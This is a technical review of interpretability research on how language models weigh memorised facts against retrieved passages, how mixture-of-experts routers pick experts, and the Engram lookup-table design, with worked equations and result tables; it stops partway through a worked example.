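Here $z_h$ is the output of head $h$ before its output matrix $W_O^h$, and the vectors $u$ turn the final residual stream into logits. A positive result means the head pushes the model towards answering "Warsaw". Yu and colleagues calculated this for every head on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from memory. They used the term "memory heads" for heads that consistently favoured the memorised answer, and "in-context heads" for those that favoured the prompt's answer.

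To test the heads, they multiplied a head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$. A factor of 1 changes nothing, 0 masks the head, and a negative factor reverses its effect. Suppose a memory head adds 3 to the logit of "Warsaw", while the rest of the model gives "London" a logit 1 higher than that of "Warsaw". "Warsaw" then leads by 2 when $\alpha$ is 1, but "London" leads by 1 when $\alpha$ is 0 and by 3.1 when $\alpha$ is −0.7.

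In Pythia-1.4b, scaling a single attention head (layer 15, head 7) by a negative factor raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86.2% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The main text gives the best factor as −0.7, which flipped 86% of the tuning prompts that the model had answered from memory, but an appendix gives −1.5 for the same head. Shifting answers towards memory was much harder, as amplifying the head raised memorised answers only to 50%. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) likewise concludes that copying is easier to induce than recall.

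The size of the flip overstates how precisely this head controls the choice between sources. The intervention also increased the number of responses that began by repeating the prompt's wording, "The capital of" the country "is", from 7,961 to 57,440. A model that has started to repeat a sentence will probably finish it the same way, so part of the gain may come from the new opening. The head's weights mostly promote geographical words such as "Italy" and "Naples", which suggests that it supplies knowledge about places. When Yu and colleagues applied the same scaling to false claims about other subjects, such as which company developed a product, answers from the prompt and answers from memory both became less common, and invalid answers increased. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) later confirmed that rescaling heads shifts the balance between the two answers, and found that a head's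 effect varies with the subject, especially in larger models.

### A head can support either answer

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that many heads do not have a fixed role as a "memory head" or an "in-context head". They compared a single false sentence with a coherent passage that supports the same false claim. In Gemma-2b, they took the four heads whose removal most changed the balance between the memorized answer and the prompt's answer when the claim was a single sentence. For two of the four, removal had the opposite effect when a passage supported the claim. Removing one of these two raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 with the single sentence and lowered it by 0.17 with the passage.

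Interventions that help individually can also interfere with each other. With a coherent false passage, the target answer had a probability of 0.03. Changing the best head raised this to 0.12 and changing the best three raised it to 0.24, but changing the best ten raised it only to 0.14.

Li and colleagues explain this with a simple two-layer transformer that can both continue a repeated phrase and recall facts. Its two heads form an induction circuit, which finds the answer stated in the prompt, but the second head also attends to the subject and writes the memorised answer. The stated answer wins if

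$$e^{C_1} C_3 > e^{C_2} C_4$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ set how strongly the second head attends to the stated answer and to the subject, and $C_3$ and $C_4$ set how strongly it writes the answer that each one leads to. Removing the first head breaks the route to the stated answer, so the second head now produces the memorised one. An experimenter who removes both, because both had seemed to favour the prompt, loses the memorised answer as well.

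JuICE avoids this by running the model twice. The first run leaves the model unchanged and saves the outputs of a few selected heads. The second run adds scaled copies of those outputs, so the correction reflects what each head did before any other change altered its input. The table shows how often Gemma-2b gave the true, memorised answer, averaged over six kinds of fact.

| Method | No false claim | One false sentence | Coherent false passage |
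|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to answer from memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Removing heads in one run (PH3, a 2024 method) | 61.2% | 41.1% | 42.4% |
| JuICE's heads, one run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
| JuICE, two runs | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

A model can therefore recall an answer from memory even when a persuasive passage contradicts it, although rescaling one head hardly strengthened recall in Pythia. A RAG system usually needs the model to follow the passage instead, and the results for that are weaker. On NQ-Swap, a benchmark that replaces the answer in a real passage with a different one, JuICE raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 18.5% to 35.3% in Llama-3-8B. A decoding method that doesn't target individual heads reached 34.7%.

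### Which source newer models follow

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, changes the heads involved. The study compared base and tuned versions of three models using false claims, for example that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false claim.

| Model | One sentence, base | One sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
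|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much less likely to accept a bare false sentence, but it had almost no effect on how often they accepted a coherent false passage. The heads changed little. The sets of most important heads in the base and tuned versions had a Jaccard similarity of 0.60 to 0.82, and only two or three heads per model family switched roles.

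Pandere and colleagues then suppressed the five strongest context heads, their name for in-context heads. In the base models, the share of answers that followed the false sentence fell by 83 percentage points in Gemma, 41 in Qwen and 31 in Llama. Suppressing five random late-layer heads made almost no difference, and suppressing the top five memory heads raised the share by only 4 to 25 points. In Yu and colleagues' study of Pythia, a memory head had the largest effect, but the two studies are hard to compare directly because Yu and colleagues reversed the head's output as well as weakening it.

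Whether tuning generally favours memory is much less clear. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the capital-city test on 31 models and added five other kinds of fact. Training after the base stage raised the share of memorised answers by an average of 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3, but lowered it by 5.0 points in the Reasoning versions and by 12.7 points in Qwen3. Different prompts may partly explain the disagreement with Pandere and colleagues. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with the opening "Of course, the capital of" changed the share of memorised answers by 95 points.

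Even irrelevant text can change how often a model follows a false claim in a supplied document. When Fouilhé and colleagues put 128 tokens about plant cells between the false claim and the question, the rate at which Pythia-2.8b followed the claim rose from 29% to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same kind of filler lowered the rate by 28 to 39 percentage points.

The studies also disagree about whether models rely more on memory for well-known facts. Yu and colleagues found that they do for countries that appear often in the training data. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) supports this for cases where both sources are active. In those cases, the odds of following the prompt fell by 31 to 40% for each unit increase in log popularity. Fouilhé and colleagues saw a clear effect in only 17 of their 31 models, and none in Qwen3-32B. One possible reason is that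 models trained on far more text also store rare facts securely.

A coherent passage made the prompt's answer more likely in all 31 models, which is the most consistent finding. Someone who uses an external store to correct an outdated fact should therefore supply a full explanation instead of a bare sentence, although a well-written false document in the store has the same advantage.

### How far head interventions carry over

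*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of words in the prompt to become more likely in the output whether or not they are relevant. Masking attention heads chosen for one relation still reduced entrainment when the researchers changed the prompt template, and it worked better for related kinds of fact than for unrelated ones. The main results also held in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and masking the shared heads did not notably harm simple learning from examples.

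PH3 showed a similar limit. The heads it found using prompts about capital cities also worked for official languages but not for company headquarters. JuICE did better across subjects, even though its heads were selected using only capital-city prompts. It keeps only heads that help under every type of conflict in its selection set, so they probably depend less on any one situation. Li and colleagues still set its scaling factors using validation data.

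Pandere and colleagues found enough overlap between a base model and its tuned version to expect that tools built for one would work on the other. For an unrelated model, researchers can reuse the search procedure but have to find the attention heads again.

A head can also pass several causal tests without holding a reusable instruction. In *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), masking one head in a Qwen model damaged the model's arithmetic with times, and restoring the head's output repaired most of the damage. But copying that output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add. The experiment didn't involve conflicting facts, but it gives good reason to doubt that a memory head carries a general command to use memory.

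Individual heads may not be the best place to intervene. *To Copy or Not to Copy* describes work by Minder and co-authors, who fine-tuned models to choose between the document and memory and found that a single direction in one layer's residual stream controls the choice. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which studies conflicts between facts learned in training, reports better results from intervening on selected heads than on whole layers. It left feed-forward layers largely untested, although they supply many of the memorised facts.

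### What retrieved passages change inside the model

Most retrieved passages don't contradict the model; they confirm what it knows, add a missing fact or are useless. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, compared these cases in three models with 17 to 80 billion parameters. They recorded the final layer's state at the last prompt token, with and without a passage. The passages were relevant (containing or supporting the answer), distracting (on a similar topic but unhelpful) or random (from another question's search results).

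Random passages moved the state furthest from where it was without a passage, while relevant passages usually moved it little. The larger the shift, the more often the model declined to answer. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Gemma3-27B on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. A question counts as known if the model answered it correctly without a passage.

| Passage | Known: correct | Known: declined | Unknown: correct | Unknown: wrong | Unknown: declined |
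|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90.4% | 3.1% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 7.0% |
| Distracting | 8.5% | 61.8% | 0.7% | 25.1% | 74.2% |
| Random | 1.7% | 97.6% | 0% | 1.9% | 98.1% |

A failed search can be worse than no search. When given a random passage, the tuned model declined to give almost all of the answers it knew. The base model still answered 89.4% of the known questions correctly with a random passage, so the knowledge was available and tuning had made the model decline.

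Yeh and Li take the small shifts as a sign that relevant passages mostly confirm existing knowledge and often have too little influence on unknown questions. The first claim is reasonable, but the second is too strong as a general account. Unknown questions are by definition those the model had not answered correctly without a passage, and with relevant passages it answered 65.2% of them correctly, so a small change in the state can evidently change the answer. The large shifts may partly reflect the difference between starting a refusal and starting an answer, since they mostly disappeared in base models, which rarely refused.

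### Tracing an error to its cause

When the passages lack the answer, a model should decline, but many models guess. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components responsible in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two of their three benchmarks resemble a failed search. One supplies a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and the other supplies a set of documents with a necessary one removed. They took the highest logit for a word that begins an answer and subtracted the highest for a word that begins a refusal. On average, this margin favoured answering in 27% of unanswerable cases.

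The researchers then gave every head and feed-forward layer an adjustable gate and trained the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. A median of 5.2% of components mattered for this distinction, and about a quarter of these were feed-forward layers. Components that favour answering act in earlier layers than those that favour declining, which are often too weak to reverse the decision. But amplifying the later group even a thousandfold hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. Training a small classifier on the components' activity worked better than amplifying them. It made the right decision 12.2 percentage points more often than a decision based on the model's own margin.

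A different error occurs when the passage contains the answer but the response departs from it. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first tested whether the model's internal state holds the evidence. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the content of the evidence, then added the difference in internal state to the run with the altered evidence. This restored the original behaviour in 81% of cases, averaged over three models, compared with 21% when the difference came from mismatched evidence. The information was therefore present in a form that later layers could use.

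To explain how it can still fail to affect the answer, Chen and colleagues estimate how much the evidence changes the log probability of each token in the response:

$$\delta_t \approx \sum_{\ell,i} \nabla_{B_{\ell,i}}\psi_t \cdot \Delta B_{\ell,i}$$

$B_{\ell,i}$ is the information that the heads in layer $\ell$ carry from the evidence to position $i$, $\Delta B_{\ell,i}$ is the difference in $B_{\ell,i}$ between the two prompts, and the gradient measures how sensitive the token's log probability $\psi_t$ is to $B_{\ell,i}$. The evidence has a large effect only if the terms are large and mostly have the same sign. Suppose three terms are 1.2, −0.9 and −0.2. The heads have carried plenty of information from the passage, but the terms add up to only 0.1, so a wrong word that leads by 0.5 remains more likely.

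Chen and colleagues tested this account on RAGTruth, a collection of RAG responses used to study unsupported claims. They found the evidence matters most at a few tokens, such as those that select a fact or state a value. Strengthening the evidence's contribution at those tokens could reverse a wrong choice once the added support exceeded the wrong word's lead over the correct one.

An external store only supplies text, and the model's attention heads and later layers determine whether that text affects the answer. A better search engine fixes errors caused by a missing passage, but not errors where the model was given the right passage and still answered from memory. A developer can check for the second kind of error by changing the relevant fact in the passage and rerunning the prompt. If the answer stays the same, the passage did not determine it.

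## How mixture-of-experts models route tokens

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces most or all of its feed-forward layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few experts for each token. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation. GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from 2025, has 106 billion parameters but uses only 12 billion per token. Research from 2026 mostly contradicts the idea that routing is a kind of retrieval, in which the router looks up the expert for a given subject, but the studies disagree about what experts do instead.

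### One token, four experts

The router gives each expert a score and turns the scores into probabilities. The layer then runs the $k$ experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their weighted outputs:

$$s = W_r x, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\, E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector from the residual stream, $W_r$ has one row for each of the $N$ experts, $T$ is the set of $k$ selected experts, and $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$. The weight $g_i$ is $p_i$ in some models, and in others it is $p_i$ divided by the sum of the selected experts' probabilities, so the weights add up to one.

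Suppose the vector for the token "Oslo" is $(1, 2)$ and the layer runs two of its four experts.

| Expert | Row of $W_r$ | Score | Probability | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| B | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| C | (−1, 0) | −1.0 | 0.03 | not run |
| D | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.14 | not run |

If A outputs $(0, 2)$ and B outputs $(1, 0)$, the layer adds $0.27 \times (0, 2) + 0.73 \times (1, 0) = (0.73, 0.54)$ to the residual stream. C and D do no computation for this token.

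OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b routes each token to 4 of the 32 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, OLMoE-1B-7B to 8 of 64, and Qwen3-30B-A3B to 8 of 128. DeepSeek-V2-Lite routes each token to 6 of 64, plus two shared experts that process every token. Each layer has its own router, so Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 48 such layers, makes 384 expert selections per token.

### Load balancing

Left alone, a router tends to settle on a few favourites. An expert that it happens to pick early receives more training, improves and becomes a better choice, while the others stay undertrained. Most developers therefore add a penalty for uneven use, the load-balancing loss. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, analyse a simplified version for a batch of $M$ tokens:

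$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \left\lVert \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \operatorname{softmax}(W_r x_i) - \frac{1}{N}\mathbf{1} \right\rVert^2$$

With four experts, each should have an average probability of 0.25. Averages of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.14, while averages of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 give a loss of 0.005.

The penalty applies to the average over a batch, so the router can still strongly prefer one expert for a particular token. But if a batch contains only legal text, sending all of it to one legal expert would be heavily unbalanced, so the penalty pushes the router to spread legal text across all the experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite a 2025 study in which models balanced over small batches ended up using the same experts for every topic.

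They also prove, for a simplified case with small scores, that the penalty makes a router ignore whatever all the token vectors have in common. The shared component must then add almost the same amount to every expert's score, which doesn't affect the choice. For example, adding 3 to all four scores in the table would leave the probabilities unchanged. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with a load-balancing loss, they found that the router suppresses the shared component in later layers. They didn't see this in Trinity-Mini, which balances its experts by another method. But Trinity-Mini also had a different optimiser, and its token vectors didn't become more alike in deeper layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

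### Does each expert master a subject?

Experts in two MoE models showed little sign of specialising by subject, although popular descriptions often give each expert one, such as medicine or law. Mixtral's developers found no obvious link between a text's topic and the experts it used in their December 2023 model, which has eight experts per layer. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) repeated the analysis on gpt-oss-20b with about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including scientific papers, legal text and code. It divided each source's share of an expert's tokens by its share of all tokens, so if code makes up 10% of the text but 30% of an expert's tokens, the ratio is 3. A subject expert would have a very high ratio for its own source and a ratio near zero for the rest. A few experts favoured code or scientific papers, but most ratios were close to 1.

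There is also evidence that experts specialise. In multilingual models, some experts respond mostly to particular languages, and researchers have removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. Lasy and colleagues point out that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but that the expert may also do many other things.

### A committee that serves every subject

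In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a few experts in each layer ranked near the top in average routing probability whatever the subject. They call this group a standing committee. They tested OLMoE-1B-7B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. To identify the committee, they ranked the experts by average routing probability in each domain. They kept those among the top $k$ in more than 80% of domains, then selected the ones with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation.

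The highlighted committees have two to five experts. In layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, even though the model has shared experts for general work. The lowest share among the highlighted layers was 29.7%, for two experts in OLMoE. Pairs of domains had nearly the same top experts, with an average Jaccard similarity of about 0.87 in all three models. For comparison, two sets of eight experts that share seven would score 0.78.

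These figures probably exaggerate how centralised routing is. The researchers recorded routing only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts usually end in much the same way whatever the subject. Load balancing also makes it unlikely that four experts would take 70% of the weight across all tokens. But DeepSeek-V2-Lite still had committees of one to four experts on 1,000 passages of web text in ten languages, with 12 to 66% of the weight in the layers reported, so the exam format doesn't fully explain the centralisation. Committee membership also changed with the number of experts used per token. When the researchers ran six experts per token in OLMoE instead of eight, only 39% of the original members remained on the committee, and with four experts only 17% did.

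The researchers also masked the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. Accuracy fell from 39% to 12% when they masked the committee in layer 2, to 9% for layer 10 and to 3% for layer 26. The model gave no answer to more than a third of the questions, up from 3% before masking. The committees matter for this task, but the study did not mask other heavily used experts as a control, so the damage might come from removing that much routing weight, whichever experts carry it.

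Words such as "Suppose", "Which" and "the" repeatedly went to committee members, while technical terms went to many different experts. Wang, Xu and colleagues conclude that the committee handles reasoning and grammar, and the other experts handle subject knowledge. The claim about grammar is plausible, but the claim about reasoning has much weaker support, because sending the word "Suppose" to an expert doesn't show that the expert reasons.

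### Routing follows the geometry of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the fact that a router only multiplies a token's vector by a matrix. Two tokens with similar vectors must therefore get similar scores:

$$\lVert W_r x_i - W_r x_j \rVert \le \lVert W_r \rVert\, \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where $\lVert W_r \rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. They prove a tighter version that focuses on the directions in which real token vectors vary most, and they confirmed the pattern in five models. The reverse isn't true. If every row of $W_r$ in the earlier example had a third entry of zero, tokens with the vectors $(1, 2, 0)$ and $(1, 2, 9)$ would go to the same experts despite being far apart.

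Mathematics and ordinary web text use somewhat different experts because their vectors differ on average. Prompts that share a format and syntax have similar vectors, and load balancing suppresses only part of that similarity, which may explain the standing committees.

A token's vector reflects much more than its subject, so the subject doesn't predict routing in detail. The researchers took solutions that 60 models had written to 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts three MoE models used to process them. For each solution, they listed the most-used experts that together accounted for 80% of usage. These lists overlapped by only about 60% when different models solved the same problem, roughly the same as when one model solved different problems. Which model wrote the solution therefore mattered about as much as which problem it solved.

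Routing can also change when the model starts generating text. In its last layers, gpt-oss-20b used the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the routing diverged as it generated an answer to the question. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers increased the model's prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%, but did much more harm on generated text. *KEEP* (2026) likewise reports that the most important experts differ substantially between reading a prompt and generating a response. The committee study's routing data come from prompts and web passages, so they may not describe how models route tokens in their own answers.

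The word "myth" in the title overstates this evidence. Any router of this type must follow the geometry of its inputs, whatever job each expert does. An expert would still have a recognisable speciality if the vectors it received shared a property that people could name. To find such properties, researchers need a way to interpret the vectors.

### Sparse autoencoders and RouterInterp

Lasy and colleagues read them with sparse autoencoders. A residual stream vector represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so a single number in it rarely has one meaning. A sparse autoencoder approximates the vector as a sum of a few directions from a much longer learned list:

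$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

TopK keeps the largest entries of the list and sets the others to zero. Training brings the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as close as possible to $x$. Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. The autoencoders for gpt-oss-20b have 131,072 features, of which about 64 or 128 are active at each token. Researchers name a feature by looking at the text that activates it most. For example, one feature in layer 12 responds to words about injuries, such as "bruised" and "blister".

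RouterInterp then estimates which features cause the router to select an expert. It uses the expert's margin,

$$m_i = s_i - \tau_i$$

where $\tau_i$ is the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. In the "Oslo" example, the other experts' scores for A are 2.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The second highest is 0.5, so A's margin is 0.5. If removing a feature lowered that margin by 0.7, A would lose its place to D. The method estimates this effect from gradients and favours features whose effect is concentrated on tokens that actually go to the expert.

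To test whether each expert has a single subject, the researchers took its 20 most predictive features and sorted the descriptions of all such features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one subject, all 20 features should fall into one cluster. If they were a random selection and the clusters were equal in size, they would occupy an average of

$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

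clusters. The actual averages were 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE-1B-7B. Features of the same expert are therefore more closely related than this chance figure would suggest, but they still cover many topics. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to injuries, programming notation, the endings of brand names and electronic components.

Both ends of the scale are approximate. An expert that specializes in medicine might respond to anatomy, diseases and surgery, which could fall into three clusters instead of one. Real clusters also differ in size, so a random selection would occupy fewer than 16.6 clusters, and the experts may be closer to random than they look. Still, an average of 11 clusters is hard to reconcile with one subject per expert.

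Lasy and colleagues suggest that experts handle a mix of topics because topics that rarely occur together can share an expert without interfering much, and because load balancing over small batches spreads each topic across experts.

The researchers also had one language model describe each expert and another use the description to predict whether the router would select that expert in new passages. They compared their descriptions with those produced by the method in *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) and by simpler baselines. The scores are F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted.

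| Basis of the prediction | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Description from passages where the expert's output is largest (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Description from features (RouterInterp) | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Always predicting that the router would select the expert would score 0.26. RouterInterp clearly does better, but in gpt-oss-20b fewer than half of its predicted selections were correct. A classifier that used the features instead of a written description reached 0.73 in layer 12 but only 0.44 in layer 16, where the autoencoder reconstructed the vectors least accurately. Routing is partly interpretable, so Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick's pessimism about interpretation seems somewhat premature.

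### From being selected to making a difference

Someone who can accurately predict which expert the router will choose still knows little about what that expert then does. The size of an expert's change to the residual stream is its router weight multiplied by the length of its output, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 0.1 changes the stream by 0.06, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 3 changes it by 0.6. Herbst and colleagues therefore describe experts using the passages where this product is largest.

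They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Most of their descriptions scored above 0.8, but they used an easier test with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, on which always answering yes scores 0.67. They disagree with Lasy and colleagues partly about which passages to examine. An expert might contribute a lot when closing LaTeX brackets and a little in a dozen unrelated contexts. Its strongest examples would then show a single task, while a wider sample of its tokens would show a mixture.

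Herbst and colleagues also checked whether experts promote the words their descriptions imply. In "address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert selected at the second "the" should raise the score of "room". In most of these tests on OLMoE, the chosen expert was among the eight largest contributors to the target word in its layer. That is a lenient standard, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token and the others contribute nothing. These tests also don't change the model, so they can't show what would happen without the expert.

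Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, did change the model. They trained models with 76 to 84 million parameters, eight layers and 1,024 tiny experts per layer. Each expert detects one direction in the token's vector and writes one direction back, so it resembles a single key-value pair in an ordinary feed-forward layer. The main router compares the token's position in a small routing space with a learned position for each expert. They made three kinds of change:

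- **Steering.** Moving the token's routing position towards an expert associated with time raised the probability of time words by a median of 321% over 44 prompts. The same change with a geographical expert raised the probability of geographical words by a median of 56%.
- **Suppression.** Blocking the time expert lowered the probability of time words by 33.7%, and blocking the geographical expert lowered that of geographical words by 23.2%. Blocking random experts had no effect, and neither did blocking the experts for numbers and linking words, which the router rarely chose on the test prompts.
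- **Rewriting.** Replacing the geographical expert's output direction lowered the probability of geographical words by 45.8% on relevant prompts and had no effect on unrelated ones.

Together, these experiments are the best evidence in any of the studies so far that particular experts influence particular outputs. Rewriting is especially informative because it changes the expert's output without changing the rule for selecting that expert. Steering is less precise because it alters the scores of every expert in the layer. The control for suppression, which blocks randomly chosen experts, is weak because the router had probably not selected those experts anyway. A better control would block other experts that were active.

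The result is also hard to extend to large models. Only about 15% of these tiny experts had one clear meaning, and each expert in a model such as gpt-oss-20b contains a whole feed-forward network. The result shows that an expert can have a specific causal role, which doesn't contradict RouterInterp's finding that full-sized experts usually have several. All five studies are compatible with experts that respond to recurring patterns in text, many of them unrelated to subject. The studies disagree mainly about how much a few experts dominate, and measuring routing at every token, including generated ones, would probably settle that.

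### Whether experts hold facts

Experts make up about 95% of the parameters in GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so they very likely store many of the facts these models have learned. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) argued that adding experts helps memorisation more than reasoning. It's less clear whether a particular fact depends on a small, identifiable group of experts.

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, looked for such groups using questions that a model could answer in some languages but not in others. For each question, they found the experts that received more weight when the answer was right, after excluding experts active for many questions. They then switched off this group, usually about 20 of roughly 6,000 experts, and asked the question again.

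| Experts switched off | Correct answers lost, GLM-4.5-Air | Correct answers lost, Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Those found for the question | 48.0% | 35.5% |
| Those found for a different question | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| Random experts, same number | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The comparison with other questions' experts shows that the effect is specific to the question. But the model still gave more than half of its correct answers with the group switched off, possibly by other means. Increasing the group's router scores did not help the model answer in the languages where it had failed, so the group isn't sufficient to produce the fact. Bandarkar and colleagues note that the experts they identified may support some step in recalling the fact without storing it. The method also works only for facts that a model recalls unreliably, and switching off experts was much less effective when the model had answered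 correctly in over 80% of languages.

Other results suggest that different kinds of facts share components. *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists the same Qwen1.5-MoE expert among the three most often used for capitals, for languages and for birthplaces. In *Deconstructing Pre-training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that masking the ten most important attention heads reduced a measure of fact recall by less than 10% in an MoE model, compared with more than 50% in a dense one. They take this as a sign that MoE models distribute knowledge more widely, but the evidence about experts is indirect because they masked attention heads.

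### Choosing parameters and retrieving a document

A router selects experts, whose weight matrices transform the token's current vector into an output that varies with the input. A vector database instead returns a stored passage, which stays the same whatever the question. Routing adds no passage to the prompt, so there is no source to cite. Developers also can't add a document by inserting a new expert, because the expert and router would both need training.

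Expert selection also follows different rules from database retrieval. A useful database may return one popular passage for a thousand questions and never return another, whereas load balancing penalises such uneven use of experts. A layer with 128 experts also has far too few to give each fact its own, although there are many more combinations. Even choosing 4 of 32 experts allows 35,960 sets, and Lasy and colleagues suggest that studying such sets might reveal more than studying experts individually.

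To count as a knowledge store, an expert or a small group would have to meet several conditions:

1. The router selects it whenever the model needs the fact, in any wording or language.
2. Switching it off removes the fact and does little other damage, compared with switching off other active experts.
3. Copying its output into a run that lacks the fact supplies the right answer.
4. Editing its weights changes the answer wherever the model uses the fact.

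Bandarkar and colleagues come closest to meeting the second condition, but their method depends on the first not being met, since the model uses different experts when it answers wrongly in another language. Their attempt to increase the experts' weight is weak evidence against the third, because the experts may have lacked the input they needed from earlier layers. Ternovtsii and Bilak's rewriting resembles the fourth, but it changed the probability of a whole category of words instead of one fact. Some newer designs give part of the parameter budget to an explicit lookup table, with entry addresses known in advance.

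## Engram: a lookup table built into the model

Engram is a large table of learned vectors that a language model looks up using the last few tokens it has read. Cheng, Tian and colleagues proposed it in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) as an addition to mixture-of-experts models. Most of them work at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that has since released a model with such a table.

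Cheng and colleagues start from how much work a transformer does to recognise a familiar name. They cite an example from Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), who translated a model's internal state into words as it read "Diana, Princess of Wales". After the first two layers, the state at "Wales" described a country in the United Kingdom. By layer 4 it described a royal title, by layer 5 the title of the Prince of Wales's wife, and only at layer 6 Diana herself. Geva and colleagues found the same gradual build-up at the end of a name in their study of factual recall. A fixed phrase means much the same thing every time, so Cheng and colleagues argue that a model could look up the result and use those layers for harder work.

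### From three tokens to sixteen rows

In their main model, the lookup at each position runs as follows.

1. The software replaces each token with a normalised form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. At "Wales", these are "of wales" and "princess of wales".
3. A hash function, a fixed piece of arithmetic that turns token numbers into a row number, picks one row for each sequence in each of eight tables. Two sequences therefore give 16 rows.
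4. The software joins the 16 rows into one memory vector.
5. A gate sets how much of this memory enters the residual stream.

No table could hold a separate row for every possible sequence. DeepSeek's released model has 99,092 normalised tokens, which can form 9.8 billion pairs. Each of its tables has about 16 million rows, so on average about 600 possible pairs share each row. Most of those pairs never occur in real text, and two phrases that share a row in one table will almost never share a row in all of the other seven, so the rows from all eight tables together still identify the phrase.

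Engram computes row addresses from the tokens, so it reads 16 rows however large the table is, whereas a feed-forward layer checks every key. But the addresses depend only on a three-token window. In the example above, "Diana" lies outside that window, so the table can supply the meaning of "Princess of Wales", but the model still needs attention to identify which princess is meant.

### A match and a mismatch

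The rows depend only on the tokens, so they are the same whatever the rest of the text is about. The gate corrects for this by comparing the retrieved memory with the model's current state:

$$\alpha_t = \sigma\left(\frac{\operatorname{norm}(h_t)\cdot\operatorname{norm}(W_K e_t)}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_t = \alpha_t\, W_V e_t$$

Here $e_t$ and $h_t$ are the memory vector and the state at position $t$, and $d$ is the number of entries in $h_t$. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn the memory vector into a key and a value. The function norm rescales a vector so that the average of its squared entries is 1, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

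Suppose one text calls New York "the Big Apple" and a recipe says to peel "the big apple". Normalisation converts capitals to lower case, so both texts retrieve the same rows. Let the rescaled key be $(1, 1, -1, 1)$, an invented vector with four entries that fits the city meaning.

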